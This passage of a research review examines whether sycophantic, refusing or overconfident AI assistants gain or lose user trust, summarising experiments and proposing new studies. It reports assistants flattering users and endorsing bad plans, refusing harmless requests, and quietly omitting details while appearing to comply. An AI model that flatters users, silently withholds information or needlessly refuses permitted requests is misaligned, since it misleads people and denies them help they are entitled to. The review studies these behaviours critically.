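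Simple probability is enough to work out whether an assistant that agrees with users deserves less authority. Whether users actually give it less is a separate question that only experiments can answer, and their results conflict.

### What an assistant's approval is worth

An example with invented numbers shows why agreeing too often makes agreement less informative. Suppose that half the plans people bring to an assistant are good, and that an agreeable assistant approves 95% of the good plans and 90% of the bad ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an approved plan is good is

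(0.50 × 0.95) / (0.50 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.90) ≈ 0.51

The user started at 50%, so the approval raised the chance that the plan was good by about one percentage point. A more discerning assistant approves 90% of good plans and 30% of bad ones, so its approval raises that chance from 50% to 75%.

| Assistant | Approves good plans | Approves bad plans | Chance the plan is good after approval | Chance the plan is good after an objection |
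|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | 95% | 90% | 51% | 33% |
| Discerning | 90% | 30% | 75% | 13% |

The agreeable assistant's objections are more informative than its approval, because it objects to bad plans twice as often as to good ones. But it objects to only 7.5% of all plans, so most users never get an objection.

A user may mistake the agreeable assistant for the discerning one and believe that an approved plan has a 75% chance of being good when the true figure is 51%. This undue deference shows up only in the user's confidence, not in the switching rate, because the user goes ahead with the plan they already had.

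Real assistants also give reasons and facts, which can be useful even if the verdict is slanted. Users can correct for the slant if they know its size, as a car buyer can if they know how much the seller overstates the car's value. But if an assistant gives good and bad plans the same verdict, users can't use that verdict to tell which plans are good.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 models available in 2025 approve of bad conduct. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only posts where the forum had decided that the poster was. On average, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. If we assume that they also side with 95% of posters who were in the right, their approval would raise the chance that a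 poster was in the right from 50% to 65%. That would make them less informative than the discerning assistant but much more informative than the agreeable one.

The paper's best-known figure, that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, is easy to misread. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the same paper, lists the counts for general requests for advice. Among replies that took a clear position, humans endorsed the user's action in 39%, while the models did so in 77% to 94%, with an average of 87%. The gap is about 48 percentage points, which means the models endorsed users' actions more than twice as often as humans did. These rates exclude replies that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected the action, which made up more than half of the replies from humans and from every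 model.

### When agreement lowers trust

An early experiment found that people lose trust in an assistant that always agrees. Carro (2024), in *Flattering to Deceive*, asked 100 people three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. They answered each question alone and could then revise their answer. Half had standard ChatGPT as their assistant, and half had a version that Carro had customised to agree with whatever they said. Everyone had to use the assistant for the first question but could ignore it for the other two.

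In Carro's experiment, 47 of the 50 people given the standard assistant used it and followed it on all three questions, compared with 29 of the 50 given the agreeable version. Stated trust rose among people who used the standard version and fell among those who used the agreeable one. Carro told half of each group the correct answer after each question. Stated trust in the agreeable assistant fell significantly among people who were told the answers (p = 0.0016), but not significantly among those who weren't (p = 0.26).

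Sixteen of the people who never learned the answers followed the assistant on every question, yet 15 of the 16 said its answers were neither reliable nor accurate, and 12 said this was because it agreed with them. Following an assistant that repeats your own answer only means keeping that answer, so the 29 people who followed the agreeable assistant throughout may not have deferred to it at all. The experiment therefore probably understates how much authority the assistant lost.

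The result is also open to doubt because the agreement was so exaggerated that Carro could not tell whether people disliked its tone or its substance. Carro also excluded 70 of the 170 participants, some because the customised assistant had given an accurate answer instead of agreeing. Participants could be excluded for that reason in only one of the two groups, so the two groups may no longer have been comparable.

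In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2026) varied an assistant's tone separately from the position it took. They had 224 Americans discuss self-driving cars with an assistant based on GPT-4o. Every version began with a balanced overview and asked for the participant's opinion. Some versions then supported that opinion, while others kept presenting both sides. Half of each kind praised the participant, and the rest used a neutral, professional tone.

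Participants rated the assistant's authenticity by saying whether it seemed artificial or insincere, or seemed to be pretending to please them. This rating is closer to a judgement of good intent than of friendliness. The table shows the average ratings on a seven-point scale.

| Tone | Shifts to the user's view | Keeps a balanced view |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

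An assistant that shifted its stance seemed less authentic if it also praised the user, but more authentic if it kept a neutral tone. Sun and Wang suggest that people accept a single friendly signal without much thought, but see two together as a strategy. Trust followed the same pattern, though the evidence is indirect. It comes from a statistical model in which stance and tone affected authenticity, and authenticity predicted trust.

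Regardless of tone, participants also reported less reactance to an assistant that shifted to their view (2.09, compared with 2.75 for the balanced versions). Reactance is the irritation and fault-finding that arise when people feel pushed. So agreement can raise trust by making a conversation less confrontational, but it can also lower trust by making the assistant seem insincere.

The pattern for authenticity needs replicating. The contrast between the two tones was significant (p = 0.033), but going by the published standard errors, neither row of the table shows a clearly reliable difference on its own. Participants also rated the praising versions as only slightly more complimentary than the neutral ones (4.97 against 4.81). If these results hold, the most worrying version is the neutral one that adopts the user's opinion, because people took its agreement as sincere.

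Sun and Wang found no overall change in opinions about self-driving cars, but the assistants may still have influenced people. An assistant that encourages both enthusiasts and sceptics would push them in opposite directions, which could leave the average unchanged.

### When agreement raises trust

The experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest the opposite. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined being in a dispute in which the Reddit forum had judged them in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In a third, 800 people described a dispute from their own lives to an assistant and discussed it over eight turns. The researchers had instructed the assistant to treat the person's behaviour as either justified or unjustified. The table shows how much the supportive reply changed people's judgements, on seven-point scales.

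| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with varied tone | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, with varied source | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real dispute, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants in the imagined disputes also wrote to the other person. About 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a supportive one.

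Agreeing with users improved both the assistant's perceived competence and the moral side of its perceived warmth. After the live chat, people rated the supportive assistant 8% higher for capability and 9% higher for integrity than the critical one, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. A warm, human-like tone had no significant effect on how strongly people felt they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends.

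In one of the experiments, people trusted the same reply more when they thought a human had written it, but it changed their judgement of the dispute no more than when they thought an AI had written it. Supportive replies had a larger effect on people who saw the source as objective. Relying on that impression is a poor way to guard against the effect, because in the live chat people were about as likely to describe the supportive assistant as objective or unbiased (7%) as the critical one (8%).

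The main problem with these results is that they compare an assistant that approved of everything with one instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user described. In the live chats, the critical assistant must have condemned some people who had done little wrong, and they had good reason to trust it less. Neither assistant was discerning, in the terms of the earlier example. Cheng and colleagues included no neutral assistant, partly because they had found that people often interpreted neutral replies as support.

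In the main experiment of *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 1,364 Americans either discussed personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant in 12 sessions over three weeks, or had no assistant. All three assistants had the same instructions about tone. To make the neutral one, the researchers ran each reply through the model a second time to remove any approving language.

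People usually preferred to ask friends and family for personal advice, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic assistant than with the neutral one. The difference appeared early and lasted all three weeks. Participants also found the sycophantic assistant more helpful and intended more strongly to act on its advice. Because the assistant tended to support what they already wanted to do, acting on its advice didn't necessarily mean deferring to it.

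People seem to have valued the sycophantic assistant without thinking it knew more. In a separate experiment with a single conversation, participants rated it well above the neutral one for emotional support and for recognising their strengths, but not for practical advice or new perspectives. Another 500 people tried all three assistants, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They were more likely than those who chose another assistant to say that their choice understood them best, but not that it gave the most useful advice. Those who preferred the challenging assistant were more likely to say that theirs was the most objective.

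The three-week trial makes it less likely that people grow tired of agreement, since participants felt more understood by the sycophantic assistant as the weeks passed. But it doesn't show whether they would have kept their high opinion of its advice after seeing the results. In each session, participants discussed a topic they had picked from a list, and the experiment gave them no feedback on whether the assistant had been right.

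### When agreeable advice changes people's minds

People who take a sycophantic assistant's support at face value should move further in the direction they already favour. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested this with 1,510 Americans and 30 decisions from economics and related fields. The decisions included dividing money between savings and shares, estimating a tax bill and choosing how much of $3 to give to a stranger. Each person made ten of them, most with real money at stake.

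Participants first said which way they were leaning, for example towards giving a lot or a little. Depending on the decision, they then talked for up to four minutes to an ordinary assistant, to one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning, or to no one. Then they made their choice. The researchers compared the choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions. If an assistant strengthens first leanings, the gap between the two groups should grow.

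The ordinary assistant was sycophantic, with 62% of the considerations it raised supporting the participant's leaning. Yet the gap between the groups' choices shrank from 1.03 standard deviations without a conversation to 0.81 after talking to the ordinary assistant. The estimated gap shrank in 25 of the 30 decisions, though many of these changes were too small to be reliable. Of 249 researchers who made a prediction, 82% expected the gap to grow.

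The more sycophantic assistant raised the share of supporting considerations to 77%. After people talked to it, the gap was about 1.00, which was not reliably different from the gap with no conversation. Sycophancy therefore cancelled most of the benefit of talking to an assistant, but it did not push people beyond their starting point.

Conlon and Schwardmann think the gap shrank because even slanted advice contains information. On questions with a right answer, people's errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after they talked to the ordinary assistant. Choices also moved closer together in conversations where the assistant stated more facts or raised more opposing considerations. The balance of arguments predicted this effect better than how much the assistant agreed with the user, and flattery was the weakest predictor of the three. These comparisons between conversations are correlational,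 but they support the view that an assistant's manner matters less than what it says.

They also propose that people expect sycophancy and correct for it. Suppose an assistant's information supports giving 50 cents, but it recommends 60 to please a user who is leaning towards a larger gift. A user who expects the recommendation to be 10 cents too high will subtract 10 and arrive at 50. If the assistant recommends 70 and the user still subtracts only 10, they will end up at 60. Under this account, only unexpected sycophancy keeps people close to their first leaning. The account fits the finding that the ordinary assistant moved weekly users of AI away from their leanings more than it moved less frequent users. However, frequent users may also trust AI more or ask it better questions.

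Another result fits the Bayes example less well. Someone who knew that an assistant approves of nearly everything should take its rare objections much more seriously than its approval. Conlon and Schwardmann found no sign of this. Supporting and opposing considerations were associated with changes of about the same size. This is only weak evidence, because a single consideration isn't a verdict, but it suggests that people may correct for an assistant's overall slant without noticing which of its statements are most informative.

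Participants also did not prefer the more sycophantic assistant. They rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. These differences are tiny, and the last was not significant at the usual level, but they don't support the idea that people always prefer more agreement. Developers don't seem to be making models more sycophantic either. When the researchers sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, including several from 2026, every model gave more support than opposition on average, but the imbalance had not grown since 2024.

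The size of the main effect is less certain than its direction. Three of the decisions were yes/no choices, where random changes of mind would also narrow the gap between opposite groups. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced those choices with ratings of certainty, the estimated reduction fell from about 0.21 standard deviations to 0.13. Most of the decisions were also fairly impersonal. Giving up a first guess about a tax bill is easier than accepting that you treated a friend badly, and the researchers acknowledge that sycophancy may have stronger effects where people's identities are at stake.

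### Sharing a person's values while disagreeing with them

An advisor can agree with someone's values without agreeing with their decision. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, used this distinction to study which advisors people choose. They gave 121 people in the UK and the US a questionnaire about their values and used the answers to build three AI advisors for each person.

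In one example, a parent must choose between a promotion and more time with the children. If the parent values caring for others above achievement, the questionnaire would predict a preference for family time. One advisor recommends family time because being present is a way of caring. A second also recommends it, but because turning down this promotion leaves the parent free for a bigger one later. The third recommends the promotion because the extra money will help the parent care for the children.

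After reading all three replies to each of eight dilemmas, participants chose which advisor they would want to ask about a similar decision. The advisor that shared their values but recommended the opposite decision got 40% of choices. The one that agreed with both their values and their decision got 31%, and the one that agreed only with their decision got 29%.

The preference for disagreement did not last. When participants chose advisors for new tasks, such as responding to an apology or screening job candidates, without seeing what the advisors would say, they did not reliably prefer any of the three. They also declined help more often as the advisor's power increased, from 12% of cases when it would only be consulted to 27% when it would draft a message and 38% when it would act for them.

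These results seem to conflict with those of Ibrahim and colleagues, whose participants mostly preferred the assistant that supported them, possibly because the assistants disagreed in different ways. Ibrahim and colleagues' challenging assistant pointed out flaws in the user's reasoning, while Park and colleagues' advisor argued from what the person cared about. People may accept disagreement more easily from an advisor that seems to want the same things they do. If so, good intent would matter more than agreement, as predicted by the view that people judge intentions first.

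Another possible explanation is that some participants thought the supposedly disagreeing advisor agreed with them. Park and colleagues inferred each person's preferred decision from the questionnaire rather than asking what they would do. A parent who values care may still want the promotion, and would then find that the advisor agreed with them on everything. The experiment also recorded which advisor people chose, not whether any advisor changed their minds.

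### Why the results conflict

The findings conflict partly because the studies compared different things. Cheng and colleagues compared constant support with constant criticism, Ibrahim and colleagues compared support with neutrality, and Conlon and Schwardmann compared a supportive assistant with a more supportive one. People preferred the supportive assistant in the first two comparisons and slightly preferred the less supportive one in the last. A simple explanation is that people like some support but gain little from more of it. The topics also differed, with people discussing personal problems in the first two comparisons and mostly impersonal decisions in the last.

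Cheng and colleagues' results on people's judgements, as opposed to their preferences, are closer to Conlon and Schwardmann's than the two papers' conclusions suggest. In both sets of experiments, people stayed closer to their original view the more an assistant supported them. Only Conlon and Schwardmann included a group that talked to no one, so only they could show that an ordinary sycophantic assistant may still be better than none.

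Whether people notice the sycophancy probably matters too. Carro's assistant agreed so blatantly that many participants mentioned it, and Sun and Wang's participants saw the assistant start with a balanced view and then abandon it. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the assistant took one side from the start, so people saw no change of position. Praise can make agreement easier to notice, which would explain why praise made a shifting stance seem less authentic. But someone who wants to feel understood may notice that an assistant is on their side and like it for that reason.

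It also matters whether people can check the answer. Carro found a significant fall in trust only among people who learned the correct answers, although the experiment was too small to establish that the two groups differed. People in a dispute with a friend have no correct answers to check against, so they may judge the assistant by whether it agrees with them. This can be reasonable, because if you have good reason to think you are right, an advisor who agrees with you is more likely to be accurate than one who doesn't.

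However, a sycophantic assistant can pass this test every time. Suppose a user is 80% sure of each of their answers to a series of yes/no questions, and those estimates are sound. They think it equally likely that the assistant is right 90% of the time or 60% of the time, and don't suspect it of sycophancy. The better assistant would agree with them in 74% of cases (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) and the worse one in 56%. One agreement therefore raises the chance that they have the better assistant from 50% to 57%, and ten in a row raise it to 94%, even though the user hasn't checked any of the answers. This invented example shows how agreement can raise perceived competence even among people who reason carefully.

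Finally, the researchers measured different outcomes. When an assistant agrees with users, they can rate it as more trustworthy because the conversation was pleasant, and become more confident in a belief because they take the support as evidence. Their choice may stay the same, since they already favoured it, or it can change if the assistant mentions something they had overlooked. An experiment that measures only one of these outcomes can't show whether agreement has reduced the assistant's authority.

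### Testing whether users learn to discount agreement

The experiments don't show what happens when people use an agreeable assistant for weeks and find out how its advice turned out. Researchers could test this with crowdfunding campaigns whose results they know but the participants don't. For each campaign, a participant would predict success or failure, say how sure they were, and explain why. An assistant would then agree or object, and the participant would revise their confidence and decide how much money to bet on the prediction.

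Participants would start with one of two assistants that follow the pattern in the Bayes example. The agreeable one would endorse 95% of correct predictions and 90% of wrong ones, while the discerning one would endorse 90% of correct predictions and 30% of wrong ones. Half the participants would learn the results after each session, and the others only at the end. Within each group, the assistant would praise half the participants and use a neutral tone with the rest. For the last session, everyone would briefly try both assistants and choose one.

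The experiment would have to be fairly long. If half of people's predictions are correct, 51% of those the agreeable assistant endorses will be correct, compared with 75% for the discerning one. Even someone who kept careful count would need the results of about 30 endorsed predictions to tell these rates apart reliably. Twelve sessions with three campaigns each would give users of the agreeable assistant about 33 endorsed predictions. Outside the laboratory, few people ask an assistant about 30 similar decisions and then record how each one turned out, so they may never get enough evidence to discover that an agreeable assistant's approval means little.

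If users learn to discount agreement, the group that sees the results should gain less and less confidence from the agreeable assistant's endorsements, and eventually almost none. The discerning assistant's endorsements should keep their effect. In the group that doesn't see the results, confidence in the agreeable assistant should stay high or grow. If praise makes sycophancy easier to notice, people who receive it should discount the assistant's agreement sooner. The final choice would show whether people still want to use an assistant after they stop giving its approval any weight.

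## Whether an assistant that never refuses is trusted less

An assistant can please people by doing whatever they ask, as well as by agreeing with them. A fully compliant assistant will, for example, help someone forge a prescription for antibiotics. Whether this reduces the assistant's authority depends on how people interpret a refusal, and there are reasonable arguments both ways.

One argument is that an advisor who sometimes refuses shows judgement and principle. An assistant built only to please would have no reason to refuse, so a refusal is evidence that something other than the user's approval guides its answers. Its agreement should therefore mean more, just as the discerning assistant's approval meant more than the agreeable one's in the earlier example.

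The rival argument is that a refusal makes an assistant seem both less capable and less well-meaning. Jäger's definition requires an authority to be both able and prepared to help, and a refusal suggests that the assistant is either unable or unwilling. People may also judge a refusal harshly. Fiske and colleagues argue that one unkind act counts for more than a kind one, and participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments were slow to forgive a model's errors.

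### Three kinds of refusal

If an assistant could do what the user asks but refuses because the request seems likely to cause harm, the refusal shouldn't lower its perceived competence much, unless the user thinks the assistant has misunderstood a harmless request. The refusal should affect perceived good intent more, because the user may see it as either concern for other people or an accusation.

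The reason the assistant gives probably affects which of these the user sees. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, classify refusals by their stated reason. Claiming inability places responsibility on the assistant, citing a policy places it on the company's rules, and objecting on ethical grounds places it on the user for asking. They sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models. Of the refusals, 70% gave an ethical reason, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited a policy and 1% claimed inability. Most refusals of harmful requests therefore risk making the user feel judged, although the researchers analysed only the models' wording, not people's reactions to it.

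Declining for lack of knowledge is different because it admits a limit. It should lower perceived competence on that question, but it may make the assistant seem more honest and its other answers more reliable. Whether those answers are more reliable depends on which questions it declines. Suppose an assistant is right 95% of the time on 80 easy questions and 40% of the time on 20 hard ones. If it answers all 100, it will get 84 right. If it declines the hard ones, 95% of its answers will be right. But if it declines 20 questions at random, its accuracy will stay at about 84%, and its refusals will be no reason to trust it more.

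An assistant can also decline to endorse a bad plan, such as by telling someone that leftover antibiotics won't help their cold. The user still gets an answer and can assess the reasons for it, so perceived competence should depend on how good those reasons are. Disagreement may make the assistant seem less friendly, but it can also suggest that the assistant cares about the outcome. The experiments on sycophancy mostly concern this kind of refusal, whereas research explicitly about refusals has concentrated on assistants that withhold an answer.

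### When an assistant says it can't answer

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, studied refusals for lack of knowledge with 599 US participants. Each participant saw replies to 18 questions from a set that included what to take for a viral infection and whether spicy food can cause ulcers. The replies were written in advance but appeared as if an assistant were typing them. One group received an answer to every question. In the other four groups, the assistant said it was unable to answer two or four questions, either without giving a reason or explaining that it had found too little or conflicting information. The table shows average ratings on five-point scales.

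| Refusals | Participants | Satisfaction with refusals | Perceived accuracy of right answers | Perceived accuracy of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 121 | – | 3.98 | 3.06 |
| Two, unexplained | 120 | 1.23 | 3.86 | 3.06 |
| Two, explained | 120 | 1.91 | 3.89 | 3.05 |
| Four, unexplained | 120 | 1.24 | 3.92 | 3.11 |
| Four, explained | 118 | 1.41 | 3.91 | 3.16 |

People disliked the refusals and were less satisfied with them than with wrong answers. Satisfaction averaged about 3.8 for right answers and 3.0 for wrong ones. Explaining why the assistant refused clearly helped only when refusals were rare. Nahar and colleagues conclude that people value a definite answer for reasons other than its accuracy. However, participants weren't told which answers were wrong, and they rated the wrong ones slightly above the midpoint for accuracy, so many were probably satisfied with answers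 they half believed.

At the end, participants rated the assistant on 13 items covering warmth, competence, trust, usefulness and whether they intended to use it in future. The ratings were so closely related that the researchers averaged them into one score. Refusals made no detectable difference to this score. The assistant that never refused scored an average of 0.09 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval −0.10 to +0.28). People with a strong dislike of uncertainty were an exception and rated it 0.41 points higher.

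In general, therefore, people neither punished the assistant much for refusing nor trusted it less for always answering. But a single score can't show whether refusals made the assistant seem less competent but better intentioned, because the two effects would cancel out. Nahar and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers could analyse the items separately, although ratings this closely related are unlikely to show very different effects.

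As the table shows, people did not think the refusing assistants' answers were more accurate, as they should have if refusals make people trust the remaining answers more. But they had little reason to think so, because the researchers rotated the refusals across questions, and half of the remaining answers were wrong in every group. These assistants resembled the one that declines questions at random. The result shows that people don't automatically treat refusals as a sign of a careful assistant. The study did not test whether they would notice one that declined only when it was likely to be wrong.

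Participants' general opinions about refusals suggest that the two opening arguments are less opposed than they seem. Average answers were close to the midpoint both on whether a refusal is a sign of failure (2.99) and on whether it is a sign of integrity (3.03). Answers about integrity were only weakly related to those about failure and frustration, so the same person can see a refusal as a sign of both failure and integrity.

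### When an assistant refuses for safety

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of refusing with full compliance. The researchers gave 480 people in the US harmless-looking questions to ask a chatbot and a motive to imagine for each. For example, a participant might ask how vaccines work either for a medical school assignment or to write a speech falsely claiming that vaccines are harmful. Each person rated eight prepared replies, giving 3,840 sets of ratings.

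A direct refusal was a short statement such as "I can't answer that." Other refusals added a reason or offered information on a safer topic. In partial compliance, the chatbot gave general information but left out the specific details the person wanted, and didn't say it had left anything out. The table gives average ratings on seven-point scales, calculated from the published regression results.

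| Reply | Helpful | Ethically appropriate | Would use again | Frustrating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.4 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 2.3 |
| Partial compliance | 4.0 | 5.3 | 4.3 | 3.4 |
| Refusal with a reason | 2.3 | 4.5 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| Refusal with a safer topic | 2.6 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| Direct refusal | 1.7 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 5.2 |

The researchers didn't measure perceived warmth or competence, but the results for direct refusal fit the argument that people see it as a double failure. Raters found it much less helpful and much less ethical than full compliance. Adding a reason raised the ethics rating by 0.9 points and the helpfulness rating by 0.6, so an explanation may improve how ethical an assistant seems slightly more than how helpful it seems.

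Partial compliance did best among the refusals, but this is weak evidence that people value an advisor who refuses. Participants rated it only 1.3 points less compliant than a full answer, compared with 4.2 points for a direct refusal, so many may not have recognised it as a refusal. An assistant that answers vaguely to avoid refusing is also somewhat less honest. If users discovered this, they might reasonably wonder what else it was leaving out.

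People did consider, to some extent, whether a refusal was justified. The published results imply that direct refusals scored about 4.1 for ethical appropriateness when the imagined motive was malicious and 3.1 when it was benign. People were also more willing to use the chatbot again after a justified refusal (2.8 against 2.2). Zheng and colleagues, however, conclude that people with malicious motives reacted more negatively to refusals. They base this on individual regression coefficients, which can't be interpreted separately in their design because the motive and the type of reply together determined whether each refusal was justified. The averages for each combination of motive and reply don't have this problem.

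People rated full compliance with a malicious user at about 5.8 for ethical appropriateness, far above even a justified refusal. But the questions and answers were harmless in themselves, and the chatbot could not know the user's motive. Almost anyone would find it strange if an assistant refused to explain how vaccines work, so the experiment is weak evidence of how people respond when an assistant refuses a plainly dangerous request.

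### Robots that refuse unsafe commands

Refusing can make a machine seem more trustworthy when the danger is obvious. In *When Robots Say No*, Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025) asked people to rate how a robot responded to unsafe commands in short written scenarios. In one, a supervisor tells a robot to carry a crate stacked above its rated capacity. The robot either lifts the crate, refuses and expresses worry that someone could get hurt, or refuses and offers to bring a dolly.

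People judged the robot safest and most trustworthy when it refused and suggested an alternative, and most empathetic when it refused with concern. Refusing here makes the robot seem aware of its limits and unwilling to hurt anyone, so it should raise both perceived competence and perceived good intent. But a chatbot that refuses a harmless question seems to lack competence or good intent.

Part of the difference may be that the raters judged a robot that refused somebody else, while Zheng and colleagues' participants imagined that the chatbot had refused them. A supervisor with a deadline might like the robot's answer less than an onlooker does. Both of the robot's refusals came with a reason or an alternative, so the ratings don't show that people would trust a robot that simply said no. Kuzmenko and Shvai also trained simulated robots to decide when to refuse, but the human trust in those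 simulations comes from equations fitted to the scenario ratings, so it is not further evidence about people.

### Later advice from an assistant that has refused

People's ratings of a refusal don't show how much weight they give the assistant's later advice, since a person can resent a refusal and still give the next answer more weight. Nahar and colleagues presented the questions in random order, so they also couldn't examine whether a refusal changed how people judged the next answer.

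The closest test is an experiment by Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*. Participants made a series of personal finance decisions with help from an AI. The AI advised one group on every decision and the other group on only some, and the second group knew it was designed to advise selectively. The researchers chose at random which decisions went without advice and kept the quality of the advice the same in both groups. Participants got no feedback on whether they or the AI had been right.

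Wolczynski and colleagues found that withholding some of an AI's advice made people who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance more likely to accept the rest, but tended to have the opposite effect on people who considered themselves less knowledgeable. This is evidence that declining to advise can change how much people defer to an assistant's other advice, but not that it does so by making the assistant seem wiser. The researchers attribute the effect to effort. Self-described experts find it tiring to keep comparing an AI's recommendations with their own judgement, and they accepted less advice as the session went on. Having fewer recommendations to consider reduced this decline. Less confident people wanted the help, so withholding it did not make the task less tiring for them.

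The experiment doesn't show whether it matters that a refusal is justified, because the AI withheld advice at random. Participants were also told that the AI advised selectively, which may have affected them regardless of what it then did. And the AI declined to advise on ordinary decisions, which is very different from refusing a dangerous request. The claim that justified refusals increase an assistant's authority and unjustified ones reduce it therefore remains untested.

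To test whether an assistant that never refuses is trusted less, researchers could vary an assistant's history and then give everyone the same advice. Participants would first watch it handle 20 questions about personal finance. Sixteen of the replies would be the same for everyone. For the other four, half the participants would see easy questions, such as how compound interest works, and the rest would see impossible ones, such as which share will rise most next year. The assistant would either answer all four confidently or decline all four. This gives two groups with no refusals, one with justified refusals and one with needless refusals. Comparing groups that saw the same questions would separate the effect of refusing from the effect of the questions.

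Everyone would then make ten paid decisions, answering before and after seeing the assistant's advice. Some of the advice should be wrong, so that researchers could see whether people follow bad advice as readily as good advice. Afterwards, participants would rate the assistant's ability, honesty and friendliness separately. If people take refusals as a sign of judgement, they should switch to the assistant's answers more often when it has declined the impossible questions than when it has guessed at them. If they see refusals as failures, both groups that saw refusals should switch less often. If the assistant disagreed with each person on only one decision, detecting a rise in switching from 50% to 60% would take about 390 people in each group.

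The researchers could then replace the four questions with requests for tax help, half lawful and half fraudulent, to see whether refusing for safety has the same effect. In another version, the assistant would endorse or advise against each of four investment plans, some sound and some reckless. An assistant might gain authority by rejecting a reckless plan even if it gains none by admitting ignorance, because the person hears its reasons and can judge them.

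## Whether assertive assistants gain more deference than they deserve

When an assistant answers a question, its wording may be the user's only clue to how reliable the answer is. "Antibiotics will clear that up" and "I'm not sure, but antibiotics might help" are both bad advice for a cold, but a user who can't check the advice is probably more likely to follow the confident version.

Assertiveness can mean sounding sure of an answer, telling people what to do, or holding a position when someone objects. These don't always go together. A doctor may be certain of a diagnosis but leave the choice of treatment to the patient, and an assistant may sound certain and then give way at the first objection. They may affect deference differently, because sounding sure suggests competence, while telling people what to do can make them feel pressured. Researchers have studied sounding sure far more than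 the other two.

### The confidence heuristic

People tend to take confidence as a sign of ability, a shortcut that Price and Stone (2004) call the confidence heuristic. In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, they asked college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisors who judged how likely various stocks were to rise. One advisor gave moderate estimates that roughly matched how often the stocks rose. The other gave more extreme estimates and was overconfident. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident advisor. They also thought that this advisor knew more and, in the last experiment, had been right more often.

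The shortcut often works between people, because someone who has looked up an answer usually sounds surer than someone who is guessing. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, varied confidence and accuracy separately, so that one did not predict the other. In one of their experiments, 377 people, mostly students, estimated the weights of five strangers from photographs of their heads and shoulders. They could revise each estimate after hearing from a fictional advisor who had supposedly seen a full-body picture. The advisor was either about 95% sure or about 30% sure, and was either right every time or wrong every time.

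Among people who never learned how accurate the advisor was, the average weight of advice was 0.93 for confident advisors and 0.60 for unsure ones. People did not give detectably more weight to advice that was right. It was reasonable to give an advisor with better information a lot of weight, but a weight of 0.93 on advice that was wrong every time shows how badly relying on confidence can mislead people.

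Confidence also made people less likely to check the advisor's accuracy. Some participants could give up one of the lottery tickets they were earning to get feedback on it. Of those with a confident advisor, 35% ever did so, compared with 53% of those with an unsure one. Among people who got no feedback, confident advisors had about twice the influence of unsure ones (0.83 against 0.42), while among those who got some, the two had about the same influence (0.67 against 0.68). The people who chose to get feedback may have been more sceptical to begin with, so the feedback may not explain all of this difference.

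Not everyone treats confidence as a sign of expertise. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that reflective thinkers saw moderately confident advisors as more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation was highly certain. This makes sense for share prices, for example, because an advisor who claims to be nearly certain about them probably doesn't understand how unpredictable they are.

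### What an error costs a confident advisor

*Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) found that an error damaged a witness's credibility more if the witness had been confident about it. In one experiment, as described in The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, participants at first found a confident witness to a car accident more credible than an unsure one. They reversed that judgment after learning that both witnesses had been mistaken about what they were doing earlier that day.

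In two further experiments, published in 2008, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney had people choose between opposing witnesses. They concluded that people assume a witness's confidence is justified until they have evidence of how well it matches the witness's accuracy, and then judge the witness by that match.

Sah and colleagues tested whether the same applies to advice. In another experiment with the photographs, 184 people learned after each of the first five photographs whether their advisor had been right. The table shows how credible they found each advisor at the end.

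| Advisor's first five answers | Confident advisor | Unsure advisor |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 4.00 | 3.67 |
| All wrong | 2.23 | 2.84 |

As the work on witnesses predicts, people found the advisor who was confident and wrong the least credible. But on five more photographs, where the advisor no longer said how sure it was, its earlier confidence had no detectable effect on how much weight people gave its advice. They gave more weight to advisors who had been right (0.84) than to those who had been wrong (0.54). The weight of 0.54 may overstate how far people followed an unreliable advisor, because the measure counted any change in the estimate, even one away from the advice.

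This protection depends on feedback, which participants received within seconds. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants, who turned away from a model after seeing it err, also received clear feedback, but users of AI assistants often don't. For example, someone who takes antibiotics for a cold on an assistant's advice will usually get better within a week or two anyway, and may conclude that the advice was right.

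### How people respond to a model's wording

Small changes in a language model's wording can greatly change how much people rely on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's".

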